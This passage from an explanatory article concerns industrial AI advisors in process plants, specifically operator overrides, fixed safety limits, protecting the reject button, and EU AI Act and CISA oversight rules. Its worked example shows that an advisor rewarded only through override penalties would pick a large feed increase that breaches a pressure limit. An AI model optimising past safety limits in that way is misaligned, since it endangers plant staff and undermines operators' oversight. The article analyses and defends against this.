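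The result is also very sensitive to those rates. If the review had put f for the unfamiliar action one point lower, at 23.4 percent, the estimated unsafe share would be almost 3 percent, and if the review had put it one point higher, the estimate would be negative. A correction like this can stop a designer from mistaking a habit for a serious hazard, but it can't measure a small risk precisely. It also stops working if operators behave differently after the review, for example because they trust the advisor more.

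A plant can prevent some biases by choosing at random between recommendations that engineers consider equally safe. In the earlier example of a strict and a lenient crew, operators would have refused about 12.5 percent of the steam cuts and about 12.5 percent of the steam increases if a coin toss had decided which crew received which proposal.

Random choice also gives operators repeated chances to get used to unfamiliar actions. When the options differ in price, it will sometimes select a more expensive one. Because it should include only options that engineers have already judged safe, it can't be used to identify dangerous recommendations.

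### Keeping safety limits out of the reward

A designer can avoid some of these problems by relying less on overrides. If engineers know that a column should stay below a certain pressure, they can make that limit a fixed rule that blocks any proposal that would exceed it, whatever the proposal's reward. The advisor then doesn't need to learn the limit from operators' refusals.

Suppose an advisor can propose three increases in a column's feed rate, or propose nothing. The column trips at 1.35 bar, and engineers want proposals to keep the pressure below 1.20 bar.

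| Proposal | Gain per hour | Chance of an override | Predicted peak pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small increase | £40 | 5% | 1.08 bar |
| Medium increase | £90 | 10% | 1.15 bar |
| Large increase | £200 | 15% | 1.28 bar |

The medium increase is the most profitable one within the limit. But if the designer leaves out the limit and charges the advisor £c for each override, no value of c will make the advisor choose the medium increase. The large increase scores highest when c is below about £1,333, and proposing nothing scores highest above that. With the limit and c at £500, the large increase is ruled out and the medium one scores highest, at £40 against £15 for the small one.

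CISA similarly recommends safety thresholds where AI is actively changing control logic, and further thresholds at which a plant falls back on non-AI control. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

Fixed limits depend on the engineers who set them, and a limit with no margin, as in Rosenthal's tests, can block proposals even during normal operation. If a gate predicts pressure from a model, a leak that is missing from the model won't cause the gate to block a proposal. So operators still need to be able to refuse a proposal that has passed every check.

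### Measured outcomes and rare accidents

For decisions about cost and quality, a plant can train an advisor on measured outcomes such as steam use and product purity. Overrides then matter less, because the data on steam use will show when an operator's habit wastes steam. The plant still observes outcomes only for the options it chose, so it needs the random variation described above to compare alternatives fairly.

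Many engineers would object that outcomes arrive too slowly and accidents are too rare to learn from. Purity results may take only hours, but wear on a pump can take months to appear. The objection about accidents is harder to answer. A plant with no accident in ten years can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an accident rate above about one every 3.3 years. No plant could accept a risk that high, and a learning system should not wait for enough accidents to estimate the rate more precisely.

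Near misses offer more data, such as how close the pressure came to its trip point, how many alarms sounded and how often an interlock acted. These measurements are still proxies, because a column can stay well within all its measured limits while a pump leaks. So the objection is right that outcomes can't replace overrides as a source of information about danger. But that doesn't mean overrides belong in the reward, because a plant can use that information by investigating them.

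The refusals most worth investigating are those that the available data can't explain, such as when an operator who accepts nearly every proposal rejects a routine one under normal conditions. An investigation might lead engineers to add a missing limit, repair a faulty thermometer or retire an obsolete rule. Any of these fixes is more useful than slightly lowering the score for steam cuts. CISA notes that AI training data often misses safety-related edge cases, and that operators' expertise is needed to supply this knowledge.

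The main drawback of investigating overrides is the time it takes engineers. A plant that investigates only the most puzzling cases will also get a distorted picture of overrides in general. It should use the random sample to estimate error rates and treat the investigated cases as a separate list of things to fix.

### Protecting the override

Collecting more information about overrides can change how operators use them. An operator who suspects that managers count refusals may let a doubtful proposal through. Suppose a bad proposal would cause £20,000 of damage, and an operator refuses when the expected damage exceeds the personal cost of refusing. If refusing is a nuisance the operator would pay £20 to avoid, the operator will refuse any proposal with more than a 0.1 percent chance of causing the damage. If refusals also count against the operator in a performance review, raising the cost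 to £200, the threshold becomes 1 percent. The operator will then accept proposals with risks between 0.1 and 1 percent, so the log will show fewer overrides and the advice will appear to have improved.

Operators who know that the advisor learns from refusals may also refuse proposals to change what it suggests in future. A crew that dislikes monitoring the column while it settles after a steam cut could refuse every cut for a month, including the good ones, until the advisor stopped proposing them. The crew might have a fair complaint about its workload, but the learning system would treat the refusals as evidence that the cuts were bad for the process. A designer might notice a sudden rise in refusals that blind reviewers mostly consider mistaken, though a genuine loss of trust in the advisor would look much the same.

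Managers shouldn't set targets for individual override rates, and those who assess operators' performance shouldn't see individual refusals. The training data can use codes instead of names, although members of a crew of four may still be easy to identify. Operators should have another way to complain about workload or a poor advisor, so that they don't have to use the reject button for that. Switching the advisor off should carry no penalty in training, because a plant can't risk giving either the operator or the advisor a reason to avoid it.

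### What the rules say about overriding AI

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, will soon require suppliers to provide high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits and interpret their output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. In a plant, a safe stop would presumably mean that the basic control loops keep running after the AI advisor is switched off.

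The article also requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't specify what a plant may do with their override records, so the precautions above are up to the plant. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Staffing and workload, for example, are mostly under the plant's control.

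These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, a group that includes safety components in critical infrastructure;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products covered by EU safety law.

Many industrial advisors may fall outside both groups. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not refineries or chemical plants. Even in the listed sectors, only safety components qualify. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, which interprets the Commission's draft guidelines, describes the criteria as narrow.

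Under the amended Act, an AI system used solely to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. An advisor that saves steam could therefore be a safety component if a bad proposal can cause harm despite the interlocks. High-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A plant that keeps retraining its advisor on new overrides would need legal advice on whether retraining is a significant design change.

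The guidance from CISA and its partners covers a wider range of plants but is voluntary. It recommends that plants limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends that safety and incident procedures include ways to bypass or replace an AI system, and that plants maintain the manual skills operators would need if the AI failed.
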